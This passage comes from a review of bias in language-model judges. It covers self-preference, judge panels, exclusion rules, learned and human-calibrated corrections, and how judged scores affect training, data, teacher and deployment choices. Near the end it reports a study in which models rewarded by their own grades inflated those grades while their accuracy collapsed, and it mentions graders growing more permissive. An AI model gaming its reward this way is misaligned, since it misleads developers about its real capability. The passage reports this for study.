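The average for OpenAI's models went from +0.6 to −0.4. The published average for Claude went from −0.8 to +0.4, but both Claude figures seem to have been calculated by dividing by five, although the table lists four models. Dividing by four gives −1.0 and +0.5. With those figures, the gap between the two families went from 1.6 places in OpenAI's favour to 0.9 in Claude's.

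Li and colleagues take this as a sign of smaller self-bias. But the individual models did not end up closer to their human ranks. Regardless of direction, their differences from those ranks total 7 places with GPT-4-Turbo alone and 8 with both judges, mainly because Claude 2.1 overshot its human rank. The comparison also leaves out Google's models, which the second judge might favour.

A panel reduces family bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose GPT-4-Turbo adds 0.2 in log-odds to OpenAI's models and Gemini adds the same to Google's. Averaging the two judges leaves both families with a bonus of about 0.1, so Claude, which has no judge on the panel, is still behind both by that amount. The second judge also adds 1,000 verdicts per candidate to pay for, on top of the roughly $20 that one judge costs.

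Panels of small models can be cheaper than one large judge. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) used a panel of GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Cohere's Command R. They took a majority vote on right-or-wrong questions and averaged the judges' scores on others. At the prices of the time, GPT-4 Turbo cost seven to eight times as much as the three together. On Arena-Hard's prompts, the panel's ranking had a Kendall correlation (a measure of rank agreement) of 0.78 with Chatbot Arena's, against 0.67 for GPT-4's.

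The panel's errors were also more even across candidates. On a set of questions that require several searches, Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy scores each judge gave the candidates with those humans gave. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5. On a second set, every judge that was also a candidate inflated its own score more than any other judge inflated it.

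The evidence against GPT-4 as a judge is fairly weak. On one set of factual questions, its chance-corrected agreement with humans was 0.63, compared with 0.76 for the panel, but telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised this to 0.73. On another set, Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel. Verga and colleagues worked at Cohere, which makes Command R and employed the human annotators. They did not test mathematics or reasoning, where three small judges could easily miss the same mistake.

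### Why each extra judge adds less

Averaging cancels errors only to the extent that judges make different ones. If k judges have equally large errors and every pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as that of

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average ρ of 0.391 among nine models, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 · 0.391) = 2.18. The table applies the same correlation to other panel sizes. The error columns show the typical error of the average as a share of one judge's error.

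| Judges | Error if independent | Error if ρ = 0.391 | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 58% | 77% | 1.68 |
| 9 | 33% | 68% | 2.18 |
| 32 | 18% | 64% | 2.44 |

At this correlation, no panel, however large, can exceed 2.6 effective judges. Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

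Ignoring the correlation between judges' votes makes results look too certain. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested differences between answers on samples of 100 pairs, using ten open models that were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Treating every vote as a separate observation produced a significant result in 79% of samples. Counting each pair of answers once reduced this to 52%. A leaderboard that treats every vote as a separate observation would publish confidence intervals that are too narrow.

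Choosing judges that differ from one another can help more than choosing the most accurate ones. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 models tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, then compared their answers with many human labels per item. The models' combined answers matched the distribution of human labels about as closely as the answers of two to four randomly chosen people would. In small panels of the most accurate models, replacing up to two members with much less accurate ones raised the panel's effective diversity by 25% to 56% and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

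These tasks don't involve grading other models, so the numbers may not apply to leaderboards. But the formula shows which biases a mixed panel can reduce. Judges from different developers favour different model families, so those preferences partly cancel. If all the judges favour longer answers, averaging doesn't reduce that preference, and the benchmark still needs length or style control.

### Keeping judges away from their own answers

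An exclusion rule stops a judge from grading its own answers, or any answers from its model family. Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) tested the narrower rule in *Agents-as-Peers*, first released as PeerRank. Twelve models wrote 420 questions, answered all of them and scored each other's answers out of 10. The models also scored their own answers, but those scores did not count towards the ranking.

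When the same procedure was used on 264 TruthfulQA questions, models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with the scores their peers gave them, but only 0.54 with the scores they gave themselves. Three of the six authors work at Caura.ai, an AI company that publishes the project's code.

Comparing peer scores with self-scores overstates the effect of excluding self-judgments alone. A peer score averages eleven judges, while each self-score comes from a different judge, so differences in leniency distort the self-scores even if no judge favors itself. Having one outside judge grade all twelve models would make the comparison fairer. On the models' own questions, where most answers can't be checked against an answer key, the correlation between peer scores and one author's ratings was 0.52.

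Exclusion also means that candidates are no longer scored by the same judges. Suppose three models write equally good answers and, as judges, give every such answer 8, 7 and 6 points respectively. The most lenient model receives 7 and 6, an average of 6.5, while the strictest receives 8 and 7, an average of 7.5. The strictest wins by a full point because its own low score is left out of its average. With twelve models judging one another, the same two-point difference in severity would produce a gap of only 0.18 points.

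A regression that estimates each judge's leniency, like that of Spiliopoulou and colleagues, can correct for differences in strictness between judges. When Margalit and colleagues applied such a correction, no model moved more than one place in the ranking. Subtracting each judge's average score would be less reliable, because the strongest model never grades its own answers, which are the strongest, and therefore appears too strict. This effect probably explains part of Margalit and colleagues' finding that stronger models were harsher judges.

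In pairwise benchmarks, a rule against judges grading candidates from their own family has to cover the baseline too. Suppose the baseline is an OpenAI model, GPT judges other companies' candidates, and Gemini judges OpenAI's. GPT still favours the baseline over the other companies' candidates, while Gemini treats OpenAI's candidates and the baseline alike. OpenAI's candidates therefore keep their whole advantage, even though neither judge graded a candidate from its own family.

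Margalit and colleagues point out that excluding self-ratings does not stop a judge from helping its own model by underrating rivals. Their models were not told to compete, but a judge could underrate rivals without any strategy if it gives unfamiliar answers lower scores. Excluding only self-ratings also leaves in place any bias towards sibling models, which Ansari and colleagues' results suggest is nearly as large as self-preference.

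Exclusion requires a lot of judging when every candidate is also a judge. With twelve models each scoring the other eleven, every question needs 132 scores, and the main round of judging took 3.9 hours. A small fixed panel requires less judging, but it needs a judge from a third family whenever it directly compares models from two judges' families.

Excluding judges related to the models they score requires knowing which models are related. If a developer trains a model on GPT answers without disclosing it, a GPT judge may favour that model, an effect called preference leakage, and a list of developers would not reveal the connection. Even publicly known relationships can be missed. Yang and colleagues say that they kept the families of their two scoring models out of the test, but one of those models was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the tested models included two versions of Google's Gemma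 3. Comparing models' mistakes could reveal some hidden relationships, although unrelated strong models also make similar mistakes.

### Subtracting an estimated bias

If researchers know how much a judge favours its own model, they can subtract that amount. Suppose a judge gives its own model a win rate of 74%, and a separate test estimates its bias at 0.2 in log-odds. Subtracting the bias lowers the win rate to 70%. But if the estimate has a margin of error of ±0.2, the corrected win rate could be anywhere from 66% to 74%, a range wider than the gaps between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

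The estimate of self-preference also has to be specific to each judge. Nine of the 20 models in Yang and colleagues' study underrated their own answers, so subtracting the same amount from every judge's score for itself would increase the error for those nine.

Some methods estimate the bias from the judge's internal probabilities. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method by Zhou and others that compares a model's probabilities before and after chat training. Closed models don't provide what this comparison requires, so for them the method instead uses prompts that try to measure an answer's superficial appeal.

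### Learning the correction from other judges

UDA itself trains a small neural network to correct Elo ratings. Elo is a rating system from chess that updates a player's rating after every game:

R_i ← R_i + K · (r − p)

R_i is the rating of model i, r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, p is the chance of winning predicted by the current ratings, and K controls how much one result counts. UDA's network chooses a separate K for each comparison and replaces r with a value between 0 and 1. Its inputs measure how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer, so it can learn to discount a win by an answer that resembles the judge's. It is trained to match the average rating across all judges, which requires no human labels.

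Zhang and colleagues trained the network on 450,000 verdicts by ten judges on Arena-Hard prompts and tested it on 100 new prompts. The spread of a model's ratings across judges fell by 63%, and the judges' average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Judges had rated their own answers between 21% lower and 56% higher than the other judges did, and this range narrowed to between 15% lower and 4% higher.

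But the plain average of the ten judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with the human ratings, higher than UDA's result, so averaging is the better choice for anyone who can run all ten. UDA could be useful for a benchmark that trains the correction once and then runs a single judge, although that judge would also have to answer every prompt. The test used the same ten judges as the training, so it doesn't show whether the correction works for a new one. Three of the ten judges that formed the consensus were GLM models from Zhipu AI, the employer of several authors.

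### Forcing a choice on each quality

Yang and colleagues instead changed the judge's instructions. The judge must pick the better of two answers on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), and the answer that is better on at least three wins. This is meant to stop one appealing feature, such as familiar formatting, from deciding the verdict.

The method reduced the bias measure β by an average of 31.5% across four models that strongly preferred their own answers. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose β fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. The other three improved by an average of only about 10% to 19%, depending on how the 31.5% was calculated. Even LongCat remained just above 0.08, the paper's limit for an objective judge.

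The method needs no training, but the judge writes more, which raises the cost. Asking for a written explanation before the verdict worked less well and sometimes increased the bias. The judges could still recognize clearly better answers after the change. Yang and colleagues did not test the method on judges that underrate themselves or measure its effect on family bias.

### Calibrating on a few human labels

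Human verdicts on a sample of answers can show how far a judge is off, and maintainers can apply that difference to the rest:

corrected win rate = judge's win rate on all prompts + (human − judge's win rate on the labelled prompts)

In an invented example, a judge gives its own model a win rate of 60% on 500 prompts. People then label 100 of these prompts. On those, the judge gives its model 61% and people give it 55%, so the corrected win rate is 60 − (61 − 55) = 54%.

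Correcting the judge's verdicts with human labels removes the bias on average but adds uncertainty. If the judge and the people disagree on 22 of the 100 labelled prompts, the margin of error is about 9 points. The 100 human labels alone would give a margin of about 10, so the judge's 500 verdicts add very little. The method helps more when the judge rarely disagrees with people.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used human calibration at a larger scale. Ten models diagnosed 300 patients, which required over 10,000 evaluations, too many for the study's medical experts. A jury of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored everything, and the researchers calibrated the jury on 300 expert scores. The jury was consistently stricter than the experts.

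Correcting for severity alone does not change the ranking. To correct for self-preference, researchers must estimate the judge's error separately for each candidate. If the 300 expert scores were spread evenly, each model would have 30. With a standard deviation of one point in the differences between jury and experts, the calibration could not reliably detect a bias of less than about half a point between two models.

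More labels would narrow that margin, but they are expensive. Yang and colleagues estimate that having three people score each of 2,000 ordinary answers would cost $5,000 to $7,500, compared with $78 for their two scoring models. Doctors would cost more. The labels must also come from people who can detect the errors in question, or the calibration will fit the judge's scores to human mistakes.

### When the dissenting judge is right

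Any method that pulls judges towards their consensus can overrule the one judge that was right. If four of five judges miss an error in a proof, a majority vote accepts the proof. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their correction can make a very accurate judge slightly less accurate, and that it can reinforce a bias most judges share.

Their theoretical argument does not resolve this. It assumes each judge's rating moves part of the way to the average, and concludes that the judges' total bias cannot increase. Suppose four judges overrate a long-winded model by 2 points and a fifth rates it correctly. The average bias is 1.6 points. If every judge moves halfway to the average, the four overrate the model by 1.8 points and the fifth by 0.8. They now agree more closely, but the average bias is still 1.6 and the only accurate judge has become biased.

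An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that agreement between judges can be misleading. When they removed the features based on the judge's own answer, the judges' ratings moved even closer together, but their average correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, below the 0.65 they had without any correction.

The argument for using consensus is that it usually did better than the individual judges in this test. A judge that disagrees with the others on an ordinary prompt is probably wrong more often than right. This argument is weaker for difficult mathematics or specialist medicine, where only one or two judges may be able to find the mistake.

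Correcting only for leniency carries less of this risk because it doesn't change how each judge ranks the answers. Maintainers can also send the prompts on which judges disagree most to a human expert or check them against a known solution. This would still miss errors that every judge makes.

Questions of taste may have no single correct verdict, so Li, Yu and Li compare the full distribution of the panel's verdicts with the distribution of human verdicts. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% the other, a panel that splits three to two matches their preferences exactly, while a majority vote would show only that the first answer won.

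## What judged scores do to decisions in model development

Developers use judged scores long before a model reaches a leaderboard. The scores help them decide which checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) to keep, which data or teacher model to use for training, which training method to report as better, and which model to deploy. A wrong choice at any of these points carries over into the finished model.

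### Choosing training data

Zheng and colleagues give a clear example in the MT-Bench paper. They trained LLaMA-7B on three amounts of conversation data, mostly ChatGPT chats that users had shared, and called the resulting models Vicuna-7B. They then tested the models on MMLU and, with GPT-4 as the judge, on MT-Bench.

| Model | Chat training data (tokens) | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 2.74 | 35.2 |
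| Alpaca-7B | 4.4 million | 4.54 | 40.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | 4.8 million | 5.95 | 37.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | 184 million | 6.04 | 44.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | 370 million | 6.00 | 47.1 |

A developer who looked only at MT-Bench would conclude that 4.8 million tokens of training data, about 3,000 conversations, were enough. Using 77 times as much data raised the average MT-Bench score by 0.05 points, or 8 points in total over 160 graded turns, but it raised the MMLU score by 9.8 points. The smallest dataset produced 98% of the full dataset's gain over LLaMA-7B on MT-Bench and only 18% of its gain on MMLU.

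Self-preference in the strict sense can't explain this, because GPT-4 wrote none of the answers. Preference leakage may have helped all three Vicuna models, which were trained on ChatGPT's text. But Alpaca was also trained on text from an OpenAI model, and on about as much data as the smallest Vicuna. It scored 1.4 points lower than that Vicuna on MT-Bench, despite a better MMLU result. The kind of text seems to have mattered more than its source. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model "a style preferred by GPT-4 (or approximately human)".

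People may like that style too, and some of the gain probably reflects real skill. Half of MT-Bench's turns are follow-up requests, which appear in Vicuna's conversations but not in Alpaca's single instructions. The three Vicuna models may therefore be about equally good to chat with, as their MT-Bench scores suggest, but those scores may not reflect most of what the models learned from the extra data.

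### Choosing among many variants

Developers usually train many versions of a model and keep the best. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) trained 21 models for each number it reported, using seven learning rates (the size of each training step) and three random seeds. All the win rates came from a single judge, Mistral Large. Picking the top scorer favours variants that benefit from the judge's bias, even if nobody intends it.

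In this invented example, a developer chooses among four checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Win rate from people | Judge's bonus | Win rate from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| B | 52% | 0 | 52% |
| C | 49% | +4 | 53% |
| D | 51% | +1 | 52% |

The developer keeps C, the worst of the four checkpoints, perhaps because it writes more lists than the others. The average bonus is only 1.25 points, but C's is 4. A bias estimate from ordinary models can therefore be too low for a model selected for its judged score.

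Selection still improves the model on average if quality and bonus vary independently. Suppose both follow a normal distribution across the variants, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_b. The part of the winner's lead over the average variant that reflects real quality is then

real share = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_b²)

If both standard deviations are 1 point, the top-scoring of seven variants leads the average by about 1.9 points, of which about 1.0 is a real difference in quality. With 21 variants, the lead grows to 2.7 points and the real part to 1.3. Late in development, the variants may be nearly equal in quality. If σ_q falls to 0.5 while σ_b stays at 1, only a fifth of the lead is real.

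Choosing among a model's answers can raise its score in the same way. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), a 7B model had a length-controlled win rate of 50.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. The rate rose to 61.6% when a separate scoring model picked the best of several answers to each prompt. The scoring model and the benchmark judge evidently favored similar answers, but the gain doesn't show whether this was because of quality or style.

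A second measure can show what developers lose by choosing by win rate. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) compares results at the highest AlpacaEval win rate with those at the highest accuracy on a suite of standard tests. It also averages the verdicts of two judges from different developers, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Choosing a teacher

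*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a student model needs GPT-4o as its teacher. In each of three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B wrote five answers per prompt, and the teacher rated them from 0 to 6 alongside an example answer from a stronger model. Pairs of answers with clearly different ratings were used to train the student with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. GPT-4o then judged the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, with itself and GPT-4-0613 as baselines.

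| Teacher that rated the answers | Length-controlled, against GPT-4o | Length-controlled, against GPT-4-0613 | Uncorrected, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.7% | 49.6% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.1% | 58.9% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 70.2% | 48.3% |

On the length-controlled scores, a developer would choose GPT-4o as the teacher, though the two students were less than a point apart before the length correction. GPT-4o may have given more accurate ratings, or it may have favoured a student that had learned to write like it. Tsai and colleagues say their data can't separate these explanations. They also have no record of which model wrote the example answers when Llama was the teacher.

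Other results suggest that resemblance to GPT-4o was not the main cause of the gains. When Mistral 7B was the student, replacing GPT-4o with Mistral Large as the teacher kept 82% of the gain against GPT-4o and produced an equally good score against GPT-4-0613. Two other versions of the Llama training pushed the student more directly towards GPT-4o's text. One always treated GPT-4o's answer as the better one and scored about 9 points lower than the full procedure. The other used only pairs in which GPT-4o's answer won and scored about 6 points lower. Both should have done well if the judge had mainly rewarded resemblance, although the changes also altered the number and mix of training pairs.

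Tsai and colleagues also allowed for the expected self-preference when they built the training data. An answer normally had to beat another by two points to form a pair, but a student's answer needed only a one-point lead over GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o tends to rate its own answers highly.

### Choosing a training method

Changing the judge can change which training methods seem to work. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) added components from newer methods to DPO one at a time, using Llama 3 8B. The table shows how each addition changed the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 under two judges.

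| Addition to DPO | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Llama 3 70B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the training formula for answer length | +2.39 | +3.59 |
| Resample the training answers by their reward | +0.99 | +1.08 |
| Require a wider margin for the preferred answer | −0.18 | +1.23 |
| Weight pairs by the model's uncertainty | −0.74 | +2.28 |
| Blend two reference models | −1.70 | +2.89 |
| Replace the logistic loss with a squared one | −2.35 | +0.35 |

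Four of the six additions lowered the score under GPT-4 Turbo and raised it under Llama. Some of the changes are small enough to be chance, since each GPT-4 Turbo score has an uncertainty of about 0.8 points. Once the length adjustment was in place, the two judges agreed on whether the score rose or fell for all five further additions that Zhao and colleagues tested.

The final method, RainbowPO, combines the length adjustment, the blended reference and the uncertainty weights. It beat both DPO and a popular alternative, SimPO, under either judge. Zhao and colleagues conclude that all its components are useful, but removing the blended reference lowered the score by 1.1 points under GPT-4 Turbo and raised it by 0.7 under Llama. They also tuned and compared the methods on AlpacaEval, so the scores include some of the selection effect described above. Without human votes on the answers, it's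 unclear which judge's scores better measure the components' effects.

The choice of judge can also change the conclusions of research on training data. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), which compares ways of selecting preference pairs, warns of this and therefore adds a test of general capabilities to find cases where the judged score improves but the model does not.

### Training on a model's own verdicts

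When developers use a judge to choose a checkpoint or method, its bias affects the model a few times. In a self-training loop, the judge's verdicts become the training data, so each round can strengthen whatever traits the judge scores highly.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model as both writer and judge. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 grading examples. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each out of 5, averaging three attempts. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a pair for DPO. Two rounds of this produced versions 2 and 3.

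GPT-4 measured the progress on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. The other tests in the table have fixed answers.

| Test | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| MT-Bench | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| MMLU | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
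| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |

The AlpacaEval win rate doubled over two rounds, putting version 3 ahead of GPT-4-0613. The MMLU score did not change over those rounds, and the other three test scores fell by 2.6 to 4.4 points. Answers became 2.3 times as long, and the win rates were not adjusted for length. Yuan and colleagues describe the standard test results as roughly maintained, and note that the training prompts had little to do with the skills these tests measure.

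Other evidence points to real improvement. Three authors compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and the later versions had a larger advantage over a model trained only on the human-written answers. The model's own judgments agreed with human rankings on 78.7% of pairs in version 1 and 81.7% in version 3. Claude 2, an outside judge, also chose which checkpoints to keep.

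These checks would have been weaker if the training judge had also run the benchmark. Suppose training raises a model's true win rate by 3 points and adds another 4 points under the training judge by matching that judge's own preferences. The training judge would then show a gain of 7 points, an unrelated judge 3, and a related judge that shared half of the preference 5. In the self-rewarding study, GPT-4 did not supply the training verdicts, so its scores are a partly independent check. They would still include any preference GPT-4 shared with Llama, such as one for longer answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that using language models for both training and evaluation needs deeper analysis, even when the models differ.

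The most extreme failure occurs when a model can raise its reward by giving itself a higher grade. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks, using each model's own grade as its reward. When Llama was trained this way to summarise news articles, its reward rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy, measured by word overlap with a reference summary, was about 0.05. With an external reward, accuracy was about 0.20. Grade inflation was much smaller when the task was to judge whether a film review was positive, which has a clear right answer.

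The self-rewarding model wasn't necessarily inflating its grades in the same way, because Yuan and colleagues trained only on the difference between answers to the same prompt and discarded ties. Giving every answer a 5 would have produced no training data. Their method is more exposed to a gradual shift in the model's preferences among answers. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the further risk that the grader becomes more permissive and scores rise without any gain in capability. Grading the old answers again with the new judge would reveal such a shift.

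Later methods use less human input. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Meta-Rewarding, in which a further judge compares the model's own verdicts so that the model improves at judging as well as answering. According to the survey, many of these methods still rely on human-written prompts or grading formats. These prompts and formats may keep the grading on topic, but they don't show whether people would agree with the verdicts.

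The checks on such gains vary in strength. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), a follow-up to the self-rewarding study, still measures progress on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) compares GPT-4o-mini's verdicts with a human annotator's on 500 pairs, and repeats its evaluation with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini as judges. It concludes that judge bias does not explain the differences between methods. But all three judges are OpenAI models and may share preferences, so the human comparison is the more independent check, even with only one annotator.

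*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) reports better evidence for its training method, which rewards a model using a judge's scores and teaches the model to predict those scores. The gains in answer quality persisted when judges not used in training scored the answers. The model therefore did not learn only to raise its training judge's scores, though the judges could still share a bias.

### Choosing a model to deploy

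A judged score can also make a small model look good enough to replace a larger one. With GPT-4o as its teacher, the 8B model from Tsai and colleagues scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B on all four reported win rates, including 45.3% against 41.4% on the length-controlled comparison with GPT-4o. But GPT-4o had rated the 8B model's training answers, written the example answers and judged the test, while the 70B model had received no such training. A company could still take the scores as a reason to deploy the 8B model, which is much cheaper to run, even though the comparison has no human votes to show whether users would agree.

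Small models often outscore larger ones from the same family on AlpacaEval 2.0. Tsai and colleagues cite an 8B Llama 3 model with a length-controlled win rate of 44.7% on the public leaderboard, compared with 34.4% for the 70B version, and caution that such a result is not by itself evidence of a better training method. They note that others have obtained high scores on the benchmark with worthless answers.

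Another case is the 7B model with the 50.5% win rate, which the full title of *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* describes as reaching "GPT-4 level". The training made the model worse at mathematics. Its TruthfulQA score improved and most other results changed little, so whether the new version was better depended on what a user needed.

Deployment decisions also include changes to a model's instructions. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 on 30 questions that it had to answer from supplied documents, with citations. Adding generic rules to the prompt reduced acceptable answers from 26 to 9. A judge that was asked only which answer was more helpful might have missed the problem, although the paper did not test this.

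### Documented and inferred harm

These studies show that judged scores can miss a large difference in knowledge, that they can rise while results on mathematics and science tests fall, and that replacing the judge can reverse a conclusion about a training method. None documents a developer releasing a worse model because a judge preferred its own writing. That harm is an inference from the size of the biases and the way developers select models. Most of the documented cases involve style, length or a limited test, and self-preference is only one possible contributor.

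A direct test would have two unrelated judges each choose a winner from the same set of variants. People would then compare the two winners without knowing which judge had chosen which. If they liked both equally, the choice of judge would have made no difference to users, however much the scores differed. Developers could run this test on variants they already have, but they rarely publish the ones they rejected.

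### Judged scores as a first screen

The argument for using judged scores anyway is mostly cost. Commey estimates that 1,000 evaluations cost roughly $10 to $50 with a language model and over $1,000 with people. At those rates, judging 1,000 answers from each of 20 variants would cost $200 to $1,000 with a model and at least $20,000 with people. If a developer had the model judge all 20 and people check only the best three, the human judging would cost at least $3,000.

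A shortlist is also less sensitive to the judge than an exact ranking. Zhao and colleagues compared seven training methods after one pass through the data. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, acting as judges, both ranked RainbowPO and SimPO in the top two, well ahead of the rest, and ranked the same method last, but they disagreed on which of the top two was better. This fits the MT-Bench finding that judges and people agree far more often when two models differ widely in quality.

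The shortlist has to include every variant whose gap to the leader is small enough for bias to explain. In the invented checkpoint example, that means all four. Screening can still discard a good variant if the judge heavily marks down its style, so developers could also keep one or two that do well on other tests. With the three Vicuna models, developers could have justified keeping all of them based on MT-Bench, then used MMLU to separate them at almost no extra cost.
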